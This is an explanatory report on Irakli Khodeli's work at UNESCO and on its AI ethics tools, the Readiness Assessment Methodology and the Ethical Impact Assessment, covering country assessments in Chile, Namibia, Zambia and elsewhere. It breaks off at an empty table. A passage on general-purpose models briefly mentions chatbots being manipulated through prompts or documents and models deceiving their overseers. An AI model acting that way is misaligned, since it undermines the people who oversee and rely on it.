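# Irakli Khodeli and UNESCO's Implementation of the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

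## Who is Irakli Khodeli, and what is his part in UNESCO's Recommendation?

Irakli Khodeli is an international civil servant at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Since 2020 he has worked on its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a set of principles and policy advice for governments. UNESCO's Member States, then numbering 193, adopted it on 23 November 2021. By early 2024 he headed the Ethics of AI Unit, the team in Paris that helps governments put the Recommendation into practice. The unit publishes most of its work under UNESCO's name, so his own work can be hard to distinguish from the organisation's.

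### Career and titles

Khodeli joined UNESCO in 2006, according to MWC Barcelona's *Irakli Khodeli*, a speaker biography for the mobile industry's trade fair. In Paris he worked in the Bioethics and Ethics of Science and Technology team, on international standards for new technologies and on programmes that help countries turn those standards into national policy. From 2015 to 2020 he ran the Social and Human Sciences Unit of UNESCO's regional science bureau in Jakarta. He dealt there with governments and civil society in Brunei Darussalam, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Timor-Leste, on matters ranging from social inclusion to bioethics. (Another biography, in ITU's *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 session page from the UN's telecommunications agency, has him in Jakarta from 2014. Little hangs on the year.)

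He returned to Paris in 2020 to support the "elaboration, adoption and implementation" of the Recommendation, as MWC Barcelona puts it. In 2023 ITU described him as also working on neurotechnology, climate engineering and the internet of things, and as coordinating the implementation of both the AI Recommendation and UNESCO's 2005 Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights. This coordination meant designing and running training programmes for governments.

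UN News' *How to develop ethical AI and avoid potential dangers* (2024) introduced Khodeli as head of the AI Ethics unit, in interviews recorded after a UNESCO forum in Slovenia that February. *Irakli Khodeli*, a speaker page for a conference in May 2025, lists him as "Head of Ethics of AI Unit". It is reasonably certain that he led the unit only up to May 2025.

It is unclear whether Khodeli still holds the post. In a written contribution to a UN commission on science and technology whose panel met that November, UNESCO (2025) listed Lihui Xu, without a title, as the person the commission's staff could contact with questions about its answers on the Recommendation. This is weak evidence that the unit has a new head, since any head of unit can delegate such a task to a colleague. PMCG's *Advancing Ethical AI Readiness in Georgia* describes an event held by the consultancy on the country's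 readiness to govern AI, where Adrian James Wright, a programme specialist, spoke for the unit. That doesn't show whether Khodeli has left either.

### What the Recommendation contains

Early in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022, the General Conference (the assembly of all Member States) recommends that states "apply on a voluntary basis the provisions of this Recommendation" through whatever laws or other measures fit their own constitutions. A state that ignores the text breaks no treaty, but it is still bound by the human rights treaties it has ratified. The Recommendation relies heavily on those treaties, and paragraph 141 rules out any reading that would weaken a state's existing obligations under international law.

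The Recommendation gives a working description of AI systems as systems that process data and information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour. It does not fix a permanent definition, because any definition would need to change with the technology. It covers the whole life of a system, from research and financing to disassembly, and everyone involved at any stage, including end-users.

The Recommendation is based on four values: human rights and dignity; the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems; diversity and inclusiveness; and life in peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles turn these values into more concrete guidance.

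| Principle | An example of what it entails |
|---|---|
| Proportionality and do no harm | No use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance |
| Safety and security | Prevention of unwanted harms and of vulnerability to attack |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | An effective remedy for people whom a biased algorithm has harmed |
| Sustainability | Continuous assessment of social, economic and environmental effects |
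| Privacy and data protection | Privacy assessments that also cover social and ethical considerations |
| Human oversight and determination | Responsibility always rests with a person or an existing legal entity |
| Transparency and explainability | People know when AI has informed a decision, and can ask for reasons |
| Responsibility and accountability | Audits, due diligence and protection for whistle-blowers |
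| Awareness and literacy | Public education about AI and the value of data |
| Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance | A part in governance for marginalised groups, and respect for Indigenous Peoples' control of their data |

These can conflict. For instance, full transparency about a system may expose private data or help an attacker. The Recommendation does not rank them to settle such cases. Paragraph 11 instead calls for assessing each case in context, and requires any limit on human rights to have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Some of the firmest-sounding rules also leave room for exceptions. For example, the Recommendation says humans should keep life-and-death decisions "as a rule".

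Most of the document covers eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance and stewardship, data policy, development and international cooperation, environment and ecosystems, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, economy and labour, and health and social well-being. In these areas, the Recommendation advises public authorities to ask whether AI is appropriate for a job before adopting it, and to prohibit its use where it would violate human rights. It also advises states not to give AI systems legal personality, and to make sure that people can tell whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine that imitates one, and can ask for a human instead.

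Paragraphs 49 and 50 of the Recommendation matter most for Khodeli's later work. In paragraph 49, UNESCO recognises that countries are at different stages of readiness and commits to building two tools for "interested" Member States. The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) assesses how prepared a country is to govern AI, and the Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) examines a single AI system. Under paragraph 50, states should set up their own impact-assessment frameworks, covering human rights, labour rights, the environment and the effects on vulnerable people. UNESCO's task of building the RAM and EIA became the core of the unit's programme.

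### How the text came about

The idea for the Recommendation predates Khodeli's return to Paris. In 2019 UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology (COMEST) produced a preliminary study of AI ethics. That November, while Khodeli was still in Jakarta, the General Conference passed a resolution instructing the Director-General to prepare an international standard in the form of a recommendation and submit it at the next session, in 2021.

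Audrey Azoulay, then Director-General, convened an Ad Hoc Expert Group of 24 members in March 2020 to write the draft. The group included Yi Zeng, director of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which published *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2022). The pandemic had just begun, and the group did this first stage of work online, from the end of March to the beginning of May, according to UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020). Consultations followed in June and July. IRCAI, a UNESCO-affiliated research centre, hosted one of the regional rounds and helped combine the feedback from the others, as it describes in *AI and Ethics*. The experts' revised text, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), is dated 7 September 2020.

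Kaushik (2021), in *UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, describes how the Director-General then submitted the draft to a special committee of technical and legal experts. In this intergovernmental stage, Member States' representatives negotiated the wording in sessions in April and June 2021. They approved UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) on 25 June, and the General Conference adopted the Recommendation in November.

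Twenty-four appointed experts drafted the Recommendation, and governments negotiated it. Khodeli was part of the secretariat, UNESCO's permanent staff, which the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance credits alongside the experts and the delegations. It is unclear how much he personally shaped the text. "Support" for the elaboration of a document could mean booking interpreters or proposing compromise language, and MWC Barcelona's biography doesn't link him to any particular clause. His role in implementation is better documented.

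### The projects that list him as contact

ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024), a catalogue of AI projects across the UN system, lists Khodeli as the contact for at least three UNESCO projects. One, with funding from Japan, helps African countries and small island states use AI and deal with its ethical risks. Two others are a network of advisers and a project on AI supervision. Being the contact shows that these projects belonged to his area of work, but not that he designed them.

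The network, AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, advises governments that ask UNESCO for help with AI laws or policies. Its members are academics, consultants, civil servants and people from industry. According to ITU, UNESCO launched it in February 2024 at its Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, and the experts mainly use the RAM and the EIA. The European Commission provided part of the funding through a €4 million agreement, which UNESCO presented as help for the least developed countries in writing national legislation. According to *Thomas Hervé Mboa Nkoudou*, a University of Ottawa notice about one member, the members come from more than 50 countries. ITU's entry lists many partner institutions, from Harvard to the University of Ghana and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but no completed assignments, perhaps because the network was in its first year.

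The supervision project began because the European Union was about to pass its AI Act, a binding law under which each member country would need supervisory authorities, public bodies that check whether AI systems comply. Few had any experience of this work. According to the European Commission (2023), the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure asked it for help. The Commission paid for a project in which UNESCO would provide the expertise. The Dutch authority's *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (2023) describes the division of labour. UNESCO was to survey how authorities in Europe and beyond supervise AI, write case studies, collect good practices and run training sessions. The Dutch authority would put UNESCO in touch with its counterparts in other EU countries and comment on drafts. Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's Assistant Director-General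 for Social and Human Sciences, spoke for the organisation at the launch.

The work ran from December 2023 to December 2025. According to the European Commission's *Supervising Artificial Intelligence by Competent Authorities*, more than 700 civil servants from over 15 EU countries attended training in person. The three case studies covered an algorithm that determines unemployment benefits, a chatbot system for public services, and the labelling duties under Article 50 of the AI Act. The project also had a board game, *Red Flag Rising*, and helped to create a Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities. Of the participants who gave feedback, 97% said the training had met their needs. This figure measures satisfaction and doesn't show whether these officials now supervise AI any better.

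Khodeli's own part is documented at one event, a roundtable for regulators and researchers that UNESCO held at its headquarters on 28 May 2025. UNESCO's agenda, *Capacity Building for Competent Authorities on AI* (2025), lists him and his colleague Angelica Fernandez as chairs of the closing session, where they were to present the day's findings to the experts for discussion and validation, for use in the project's final products.

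### Can a voluntary text constrain anyone?

An obvious objection is that the Recommendation binds nobody and is worded mostly in terms of what "should" be done. Governments face no penalty for disregarding it, and companies, which build most of the systems it covers, did not adopt it. States also largely monitor themselves. Under paragraph 131, they evaluate their own policies "according to their specific conditions", and UNESCO "can contribute" methods and research.

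The position of the United States strengthens the objection. Many of the leading AI companies are American, and the country was not a member of UNESCO when the General Conference adopted the Recommendation. It rejoined in 2023, which is why later accounts, including UN News's, give the figure of 194 Member States. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw again, effective 31 December 2026. On that timetable, the country has only a few weeks of membership left as of early December 2026.

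UNESCO replies that the Recommendation is meant to guide national law. Its first stated objective is to help states formulate "their legislation, policies or other instruments", and a parliament can make that guidance binding, which UNESCO cannot do. UNESCO has also argued that, unlike other international instruments, the Recommendation comes with chapters on monitoring and the two assessment tools "to ensure real change on the ground".

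The argument from national law seems the stronger of the two. The monitoring chapters rely on self-evaluation, which does not answer the worry about enforcement, and governments also choose whether to use the tools. Many have chosen to. UNESCO was assisting over fifty countries by October 2023, and two years later it put the number using the RAM at more than 70. These figures show that governments are adopting the tools, but not that the tools constrain them. An essay in Aftoleksi (2026), a small Greek outlet, published in the Recommendation's fifth-anniversary year, acknowledged that nobody could yet say definitively how far, if at all, the Recommendation had influenced the course of AI.

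The Dutch project shows both the use and the limit of UNESCO's approach. The officials learned from UNESCO's case studies and training, with the Recommendation as one of their reference points, but the legal duty they will enforce against a company comes from the EU's AI Act.

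## How do UNESCO's two assessment tools work?

The RAM and the EIA are both questionnaires with instructions. The RAM is for a whole country, and the EIA is for a single AI system. UNESCO launched both on 13 December 2022, at the first Global Forum in Prague, and published the full texts in 2023.

### The questions in the RAM

UNESCO's staff wrote the first draft of the RAM from desk research. More than 20 outside experts then commented on it in five groups, one for each dimension of readiness, according to UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023). The document credits the staff only as a group, so it is unclear whether Khodeli wrote any of it.

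The questionnaire begins with a few general questions, such as whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service. The rest follow the five dimensions.

| Dimension | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|
| Legal | A national AI strategy; a data protection law; rules for government purchases of AI |
| Social and cultural | The gender gap in internet use; public trust in AI; online data for training AI in Indigenous languages |
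| Scientific and educational | Research spending as a share of GDP; publications on AI ethics per capita; AI courses for the general public |
| Economic | The share of job vacancies that require AI skills; companies' spending on AI services; a strategy for AI's effects on jobs |
| Technical | The share of people with electricity; the distance to the closest data centre; participation in setting AI standards |

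A government can pass a law and never enforce it, so UNESCO added follow-up questions to its yes-or-no questions about laws. A country with a data protection law must answer eleven, including whether people can delete their data, whether the law provides for enforcement and compensation, whether public bodies have to meet the same standards as companies, and whether there is a data protection authority and what its mandate is. A country without such a law must report whether one is being prepared. For a national AI strategy, the follow-up questions cover its budget, its implementation plan and whether any body is in charge of carrying it out.

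Most of these questions concern what a law contains. The standard question about whether a law works is whether anyone has assessed its efficacy. If nobody has, the team can record that, but the RAM includes no method for measuring efficacy, such as counting complaints or fines. UNESCO encourages teams to add details that the questionnaire doesn't request, so the assessment depends heavily on how thorough the team is.

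Khodeli used data protection to illustrate the RAM when UNESCO launched it in Jakarta on 27 May 2024. Rumah Pemilu's *Unesco Launches Instrument for Assessment of a Country’s AI Readiness*, a report on an Indonesian elections website, quotes him asking whether a country has a personal data protection law, whether it is preparing one if not, and how effectively the law gives people protection and control over their data. He credited the tool to experts from various countries who had helped the UNESCO secretariat. The article calls him head of the Social and Human Sciences Unit at UNESCO Jakarta. That title is probably out of date, because MWC Barcelona's biography has him in the post only until 2020, and UN News had introduced him as head of the AI ethics unit earlier in 2024.

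The same article lists older readiness indices by Oxford Insights, the Oliver Wyman Forum and Capgemini Consulting, and notes that most such indices leave out a country's legal framework and its social and cultural conditions. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026) concludes that readiness depends as much on legal institutions as on technical assets. In Bangladesh, the Cyber Security Act of 2023 has raised human rights concerns and data protection reform is still under debate, and an index that covered only networks and computers would miss both problems.

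The RAM's numerical indicators are weaker than its legal questions. One of its two measures of AI talent is the number of "Kaggle grandmasters" per capita. Kaggle hosts data science competitions online, and grandmaster is its highest rank. The rank is so rare that in a small country the figure can double or drop to zero when one person moves. The figure also misses skilled engineers who don't enter competitions. Other indicators use the number of LinkedIn members with AI skills, contributions to AI projects on GitHub and a country's place in a Coursera ranking, so they partly measure how popular those American platforms are in a country. The cybersecurity score that Khodeli mentioned in Jakarta comes from Comparitech, a consumer website that reviews security software.

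UNESCO responds that it doesn't intend to rank countries, that it combines the numbers with qualitative questions, and that a country can update figures it considers outdated. This is a fair defence against using the RAM to rank countries, but it doesn't make the count of grandmasters informative, and a sensible team will probably ignore that count.

*Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (2024), which covers Mauritius, Egypt, Kenya and Angola, concludes that existing readiness assessments fail to capture the position of African states and calls for more qualitative analysis of their strategies and governance. The paper criticises readiness assessments in general, and the RAM's many open questions partly address that criticism.

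### How a country carries out the assessment

An annex to the RAM contains a sample procedure for UNESCO's field offices, which they can adapt to the country and the budget. The office begins by seeking support from senior politicians, so that ministries will cooperate, while also setting up the National Stakeholder Team. Ideally the team includes UNESCO staff, the ministry in charge of AI, other ministries, academics from several faculties, civil society and a company representative.

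The document is inconsistent about who conducts the assessment. In the main text, an independent consultant or research organisation conducts it with the team's support. In the annex, the team leads, and UNESCO "could" hire a local consultant to coordinate. The difference matters because some of the team's members work for the government under assessment.

A national launch event follows, where politicians publicly back the project, UNESCO trains the team, and everyone agrees on a plan with milestones. There may then be a mid-term workshop to identify what is missing. If some data is hard to get, UNESCO may go back to the senior officials who support the project. At a concluding workshop, a wider group comments on the draft country report, and the team discusses whether to adopt the EIA. UNESCO then publishes the country report online. It includes a roadmap, designed in consultation with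 the government, of the institutions the country needs to build or strengthen. A government can ask to repeat the exercise later to track its progress.

UNESCO worked on Chile's assessment for a year with the government and the firm Foresight Consultancy. It supplemented the results by consulting more than 300 people, including AI experts, civil society representatives and members of the public.

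The assessment relies on the government's goodwill at every stage. With support from senior politicians, UNESCO can work around an unhelpful ministry, but not an unhelpful cabinet. Having academics and civil society on the team should make it harder for officials to play down gaps. Still, the government helps design the roadmap, and the recommendations it likes least could easily become vaguer.

Even a willing government may lack some of the data. UNESCO accepts that teams may be unable to answer every question, and asks only for enough answers to cover each category. Where an international dataset leaves a country out, the team can use local figures "even if not fully comparable". UNESCO also hopes that gaps will prompt governments to start collecting the data. This flexibility seems sensible for advising one country, but it makes comparisons between countries less reliable, and UNESCO also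 presents comparative information as a benefit of the RAM.

### The questions in the EIA

UNESCO wrote the EIA mainly for officials who buy AI systems, because government purchases are one of the main ways algorithms enter sensitive public services. Companies that develop AI can use it too. According to UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), officials should start it while still designing the project, use it again when choosing a supplier and writing the contract, and revisit their answers regularly once the system is running.

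It begins with four scoping sections. In the project description, the team explains what problem the system is meant to solve, who will use it, whether users can opt out of its output, and whether it is built on an existing model. In the proportionality section, the team gives its reasons for using AI at all and says whether it considered options without an algorithm or a computationally simpler method. Under project governance, the team names the person with final authority and considers whose perspectives are missing among its members. In the last scoping section, the team plans how to involve the people the system will affect, including those with the least power to influence it.

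The proportionality section also covers the two uses that the Recommendation excludes, mass surveillance and social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics). The team has to establish that its project is intended for neither before going further. It also has to consider whether someone else could adapt the system for either use, and what would prevent that. The officials who want the system answer these questions themselves, and the EIA doesn't require anyone else to check the answers.

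Seven sections on the Recommendation's principles come next. They ask whether the system is safe, fair and sustainable, how it protects personal data, whether people oversee it, whether its workings are open and someone answers for them, and whether the public understands it. (The scoping sections already deal with the two remaining principles, proportionality and multi-stakeholder governance.)

Each of the seven sections has two halves. In the first, the team describes its procedural safeguards. Under safety, for instance, it has to explain how it would know if someone had corrupted the training data. In the second, it lists the good and bad effects the system could have where it will be used. The split is useful because a team can follow every recommended procedure and still build a system that hurts people.

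Buyers often can't answer all of these questions alone. UNESCO lets them decide who answers what, but gives two examples. In the first, a public body doesn't own the data or know exactly what the product will look like. It can describe the project, justify the use of AI and fill in part of the governance section. It either sends most of the other questions to the bidders, whose answers can count in the selection, or waits to answer them until it has chosen a supplier. In the second, a public body is commissioning an image recognition system that will use its own database of images, and has already consulted the people concerned. It can also answer the questions on stakeholder engagement, most of those on privacy and some of those on bias in the data. UNESCO suggests that buyers write any resulting requirements into the contract, and encourages public bodies to publish the completed assessment.

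### A worked example from Chile

In 2024, Aisen Etcheverry, then Chile's science minister, told UN News that the country's social benefits agency had built a model to predict which people were least likely to claim the benefits they were entitled to. The agency then sent staff to visit those people and tell them about their rights. The answers below illustrate how a team could take such a model through the EIA. They don't describe anything the agency did.

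The project description is easy to write, since the aim is to reach people who miss out on support. Proportionality is harder to show, because if the agency already knows who is entitled to a benefit, it could perhaps pay them automatically, or write to all of them, without predicting anyone's behaviour. The team might reasonably answer that the law requires an application and that earlier letters went unanswered. The model isn't meant for social scoring, but it ranks people by their expected behaviour, and another agency could use the ranking to look for "unreliable" citizens, so the team would need to restrict access to it. For the engagement plan, the team could interview people who had failed to claim a benefit in the past, as they need the system most and have little say in it.

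On the procedural side, the privacy questions cover whether the system links different databases, which this one probably would, and whether people consented. Under human oversight, the team could answer that the model does not deny anyone anything and that a member of staff makes each visit. Under transparency, the team would have to decide whether to tell people that an algorithm had selected them.

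The team would then record each possible effect. An annex explains the ratings, which UNESCO adapted from methods for assessing companies' impact on human rights. An entry for a harmful effect might look like this.

| Field | Options | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Free text | The model overlooks eligible people who rarely appear in official records, so nobody visits them |
| Scale (gravity) | Moderate or minor, serious, critical, catastrophic | Serious |
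| Scope: who is affected | Primary, secondary, unexpected or unintended | Primary: the people overlooked; secondary: their families |
| Scope: timescale | Short-term, medium-term, long-term, intergenerational | Medium-term |
| Remediability | Very low, low, medium, high | Low |
| Likelihood | Low, medium, high, very high | High |
| Effect of existing safeguards | Free text | Partial: staff compare visits by region, sex and age |
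| Further mitigation | Free text | Visits to a random sample of people the model did not select |
| Cases for stopping the system at once | Free text | Officials use the predictions to cut benefits |
| Cases for investigation and redress, with a time limit | Free text | An eligible person reports being missed; the agency responds within 30 days |

For a beneficial effect, the team rates its significance instead of its gravity, and leaves out remediability and mitigation.

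Assessors could easily disagree about the ratings. In the annex, a "serious" harm causes a temporary loss of, for example, dignity or autonomy, and a "critical" one causes a significant and enduring loss. A family that went without support for years could well argue for "critical". Remediability is "low" here because the annex gives economic loss as an example of that level, but if the agency can pay arrears, "medium" might be fairer. UNESCO admits that severity depends partly on "the arbitrary judgement of project teams". It also provides no formula for combining the ratings and no threshold at which a buyer has to reject a system, so two honest teams could fill in the same form and reach opposite decisions.

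### The pilots in Latin America

UNESCO tested the EIA with GobLab, a unit of Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez (UAI) that already had experience with similar tools. A notice from Chile's finance ministry, *Ministerios de Ciencia y Hacienda lanzan herramientas para un desarrollo responsable*, describes two tools the university designed for public bodies: a form for disclosing how an algorithm works and a tool for measuring bias. GobLab has also worked on getting public buyers to check AI systems for bias, according to Indice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms*.

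The main account of the pilots is a case study by Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, which says it used AI in writing the text. It dates the launch to 2024 and describes pilots in three countries. In Colombia, the city government of Bogotá assessed Chatico, a virtual assistant that, according to IRCAI's *Chatico*, gives residents information about services such as education, transport and public health. In Peru, the government's digital transformation secretariat brought together five public bodies, with systems in agriculture, energy regulation, environmental certification and education. In Paraguay, the private firm Excelsis tried the EIA on a generative AI chatbot it uses for company data.

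Teams typically needed one or two sessions of about half a day each. Participants told the organisers that the EIA had started conversations about responsible AI that their institutions hadn't been having, and several called the experience transformative. In Bogotá, it raised practical questions about how the city managed citizens' data and whether the chatbot's governance was sufficient. But Apolitical notes that the published record doesn't detail what changed afterwards. The pilots are therefore decent evidence that the EIA helps officials notice problems, but they don't yet show that it helps fix them.

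The teams also ran into difficulties. The Peruvian bodies found that one method had to fit very different systems, and the Paraguayan pilot exposed gaps between the EIA and the country's own rules. Participants asked for an interactive online version, plainer language, and modules so that each institution could concentrate on the parts relevant to it. They also wanted environmental and social indicators. The EIA already has a section on sustainability, but it consists mostly of open questions, and a city official may not know how to estimate a chatbot's power consumption.

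The short sessions also may not be enough to identify a project's impacts. In the EIA's annex, UNESCO says that this requires consulting the people who might be affected, in proportion to the size of the project, which a few colleagues can't do in an afternoon.

### What buyers can learn from suppliers

Much of the EIA depends on information that only the supplier has, such as how it tested the system and where the training data came from. UNESCO acknowledges this and recommends talking openly with the supplier and putting the questions into the tender. A tender gives the buyer some leverage, because a company that refuses to answer can lose the contract, but it also gives every bidder a reason to answer favourably. The EIA includes questions about outside audits but doesn't require an audit.

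Experience with a similar method suggests that access to developers makes a big difference. GIZ, the German development agency, and Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, carried out light assessments of AI systems in lower-income countries. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports that these assessments found material, actionable risks in every system examined, even though they were far less than full audits. It also reports that each assessment makes the next one cheaper, because the templates and questions already exist. The EIA should benefit in the same way, since it is also a published set of questions that anyone can reuse. But those assessors worked with the teams developing the systems, and an official buying a finished product from a foreign company may have nobody comparable to talk to.

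Researchers find the EIA's content useful. *Impact Matters!* (2026), which presents a method for auditing AI projects, draws on the EIA's principles and an EU assessment list. The EIA has well over a hundred questions. The paper observes that ISO/IEC 42005, a comparable international standard, sets out the topics for an impact assessment but no concrete questions.

### The most capable general-purpose models

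Neither tool covers in much depth the risks of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The RAM has no indicator for them. A country can complete it without reporting whether any public body can test such a model for dangerous capabilities, or what the government would do if one caused a serious accident. The closest question in the RAM is whether regulators or courts can demand information about an AI system's inner workings.

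In the EIA, these models appear mostly as components. The team states whether its system relies on an off-the-shelf model and lists the risks that come with it, such as biases inherited from the training data. The safety section warns that attackers can manipulate a chatbot through its prompts or through documents it reads. Officials could use the "catastrophic" rating for a model that might contribute to loss of life. But the EIA doesn't tell them to ask whether the developer has tested the model for behavior such as deceiving its overseers or helping someone build a weapon.

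The omission is defensible in the EIA. A procurement officer in a city government can't evaluate a frontier model and shouldn't have to, since that is a job for developers and national regulators. This defence doesn't apply to the RAM, because a readiness assessment should cover whether a country has regulators who could do that job.

UNESCO is working on both tools. Its November 2025 contribution to the UN's science and technology commission lists "refining the methodology" of the RAM and synthesizing completed assessments among the tasks of a project funded by the Patrick McGovern Foundation. The same document describes a European Commission-supported project to pilot the RAM and the EIA in 18 countries. Apolitical reports that UNESCO is using the Latin American teams' recommendations to revise the EIA, but none of the changes it lists concerns general-purpose models. As of December 2026,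 UNESCO doesn't seem to have published a new version of either tool.

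## What have the country assessments found, and what followed?

More than 70 countries have started a readiness assessment, but it is unclear how many have finished one. The results tend to show weak data protection, too few skilled people, and poor internet access outside the cities. Several governments say they have used the results in national AI policies. Most were already working on those policies, so it is hard to tell how much the assessments changed.

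### Assessments begun and assessments finished

UNESCO mostly counts the countries that are using the RAM, whatever stage they have reached. That number rose from just over 50 in October 2023 to 58 in September 2024, according to slides that the Asian Development Bank (ADB) put online. In November 2025 UNESCO put it at over 70. It was still "more than 70" in July 2026, when Malawi's science and technology commission, NCST (2026), wrote about the country's own assessment. The figure almost certainly includes unfinished assessments, because Malawi itself had only a draft report at that point, although NCST's wording suggests that all of these countries have finished.

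There is no equally clear figure for completed assessments. Individual announcements and UNESCO's summaries show results for at least 14 countries: Cambodia, Chile, Egypt, El Salvador, Georgia, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Namibia, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Senegal, South Africa and Zimbabwe. The number is probably higher, since many launches get only local coverage. Chile finished first, in 2023. The Netherlands was the first in Europe to finish, in May 2025, according to TNO's *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI* (2025). Other countries have done little more than hold a launch event, including Ghana (CADE, *Ghana launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment to guide ethical AI policy*) and Kazakhstan (Digital Watch, *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment initiative*).

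### The Japanese-funded project in Africa and small island states

The Japanese-funded project that lists Khodeli as its contact took the RAM to many African countries. ITU dates the project from 2022 to 2024 and says it focused particularly on gender inequality and discrimination. The project description includes developing the RAM and the EIA, so Japan seems to have helped pay for both developing and using the tools.

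UNESCO has since described two phases. In the first, it piloted the RAM in six countries and then extended it to 12 more. The second added six, for a total of 24. It is unclear how these phases fit ITU's dates, because Namibia published a report with Japanese support in August 2025.

UNESCO's summary of results from African countries, some of which had other funders, mostly covers access and skills. In Kenya, 17% of the rural population had an internet connection, compared with 44% in urban areas, and most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi. In South Africa, only 15% of people had basic computing skills, against a global average of roughly 44%. In Senegal, AI farming tools developed with data only from urban, French-speaking regions worked badly in the countryside and in local languages. The Senegalese finding is probably the most useful, because a ministry could look up the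 Kenyan and South African figures without an assessment but would have to talk to users to learn that the farming tools work badly in the countryside.

### Zambia and the four-month assessment

Khodeli's personal role is clearest in Zambia. In the first half of 2025 he met Larry Mweetwa, a director at Zambia's technology and science ministry, at UNESCO's Paris headquarters. Efficacy News' *UNESCO Partners with Zambia to Assess AI Readiness for Sustainable Development* reports that he promised a four-month assessment by qualified experts, who would identify the opportunities and challenges in the country's adoption of AI. He called the assessment a crucial step towards understanding Zambia's specific needs and "not just an exercise in ranking." Mweetwa said the government also planned a national AI council and working groups for particular sectors.

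More than a year later, the assessment was still in progress. In June 2026 the ministry opened a two-day expert consultation on it in Lusaka, according to Lusaka Times' *RAM 2.0 consultation to guide ethical, inclusive AI for economic growth* (2026). By then UNESCO had chosen Zambia as a pilot country for RAM 2.0, a revised version of the tool. As of December 2026, there doesn't seem to be a published country report.

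Khodeli may have meant four months of research, not four months from his announcement, and the move to RAM 2.0 could explain some of the delay. The assessment is supposed to inform Zambia's next national AI strategy, and the current one expires at the end of 2026. If the results come much later, the ministry will have to write the new strategy without them or go without a strategy for a while.

Abdul Lamin, UNESCO's regional head of social and human sciences, told the Lusaka meeting that a strategy alone does not make a country ready, because the country also needs regulation, infrastructure, skills and institutions to carry it out. He added that the RAM is valuable partly because it brings together government, universities, companies, civil society, young people and the media, and not only because it produces a report. This benefit is plausible, but it is much harder to check than whether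 a report came out.

### Namibia and Malawi

Namibia has got further. In August 2025, its National Commission on Research, Science and Technology (NCRST) released a country report it had produced with UNESCO and Japanese support, according to TechAfrica News' *Namibia Unveils Landmark AI Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). The assessors found no binding rules on AI, little expertise and low public awareness. Only 1,311 of the country's 2,004 schools had internet access in 2023.

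They also found that public bodies' responsibilities overlap. *African Strategies for Tapping into Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an analysis by CIPIT, a research centre at Kenya's Strathmore University, lists the Namibian bodies concerned: the ICT ministry, the communications regulator it oversees, the education ministry, the NCRST and the Prime Minister's office. CIPIT considers the lack of a data protection law especially worrying in health care, education and public services. Namibia has had a draft bill since 2023.

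Van der Walt reported in *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready* that the assessors recommended AI-specific regulation and a national institute for responsible AI. Gaiseb wrote in *Namibia assesses AI readiness* that a national AI strategy and an advisory council were to follow the launch.

The strategy was still unfinished the following year. Three NCRST officials, Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen (2026), wrote in *Building artificial intelligence readiness through coordination and collaboration* that the working group that had contributed to the assessment was now helping to develop the strategy. Their list of next steps still included the institute and the data protection and cybersecurity laws, which were among the assessment's main recommendations.

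Most of these recommendations were also older than the assessment. In 2022 a government task force had already proposed a national AI institute and pointed to the lack of skills and infrastructure. Southern African ministers had called for data protection laws in the Windhoek Statement, which came out of an earlier UNESCO forum. The assessment was useful because it gathered these points in one document and gave the NCRST a basis for its strategy. But if Namibia eventually gets the institute or the bill, the idea will not have come from the assessment.

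Malawi is at an earlier stage. On 22 July 2026, officials, academics and other stakeholders met in Lilongwe to discuss and validate a draft report. NCST wrote that the education ministry and Malawi's National Commission for UNESCO were preparing the report using interviews, desk research and data from public bodies, companies and civil society.

ITWeb Africa's *Malawi moves to strengthen AI ecosystem* reports that 27.7% of Malawi's population is online and 4.2% of households own a computer. UNESCO recommended data protection, joint investment in energy and cybersecurity, affordable internet access, and AI systems adapted to the country. The government intends to use the report for its national AI strategy. With so few people online, electricity and cheap data may matter more to most Malawians in the next few years than any rule specific to AI, and the draft covers both.

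Zimbabwe's information minister presented the country's assessment report at a press briefing after a cabinet meeting, according to Jeke in *Zimbabwe Takes Lead in Ethical AI Deployment*. This is a good sign that the government will act on the report, but it doesn't show that it has.

### Chile, India, Indonesia, El Salvador and Georgia

Elsewhere, UNESCO has worked with quite different partners. In Chile, it hired the consultancy Foresight, a commission of several ministries filled in the questionnaire, and the organisers held workshops in six parts of the country, according to *RAM Methodology*, an article on the website of ILIA, the Latin American AI index. In India, UNESCO worked with the government's IndiaAI Mission and a law firm, Ikigai Law. They spent 18 months on the assessment and consulted more than 600 people in Delhi, Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Guwahati (UNESCO, 2026). El Salvador's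 national AI agency, ANIA, cooperated with UNESCO on the country's report, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. UNESCO's November 2025 summary included some results for Indonesia, where Khodeli had presented the RAM in 2024.

| Country | Main gaps | Recommendations or priorities | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
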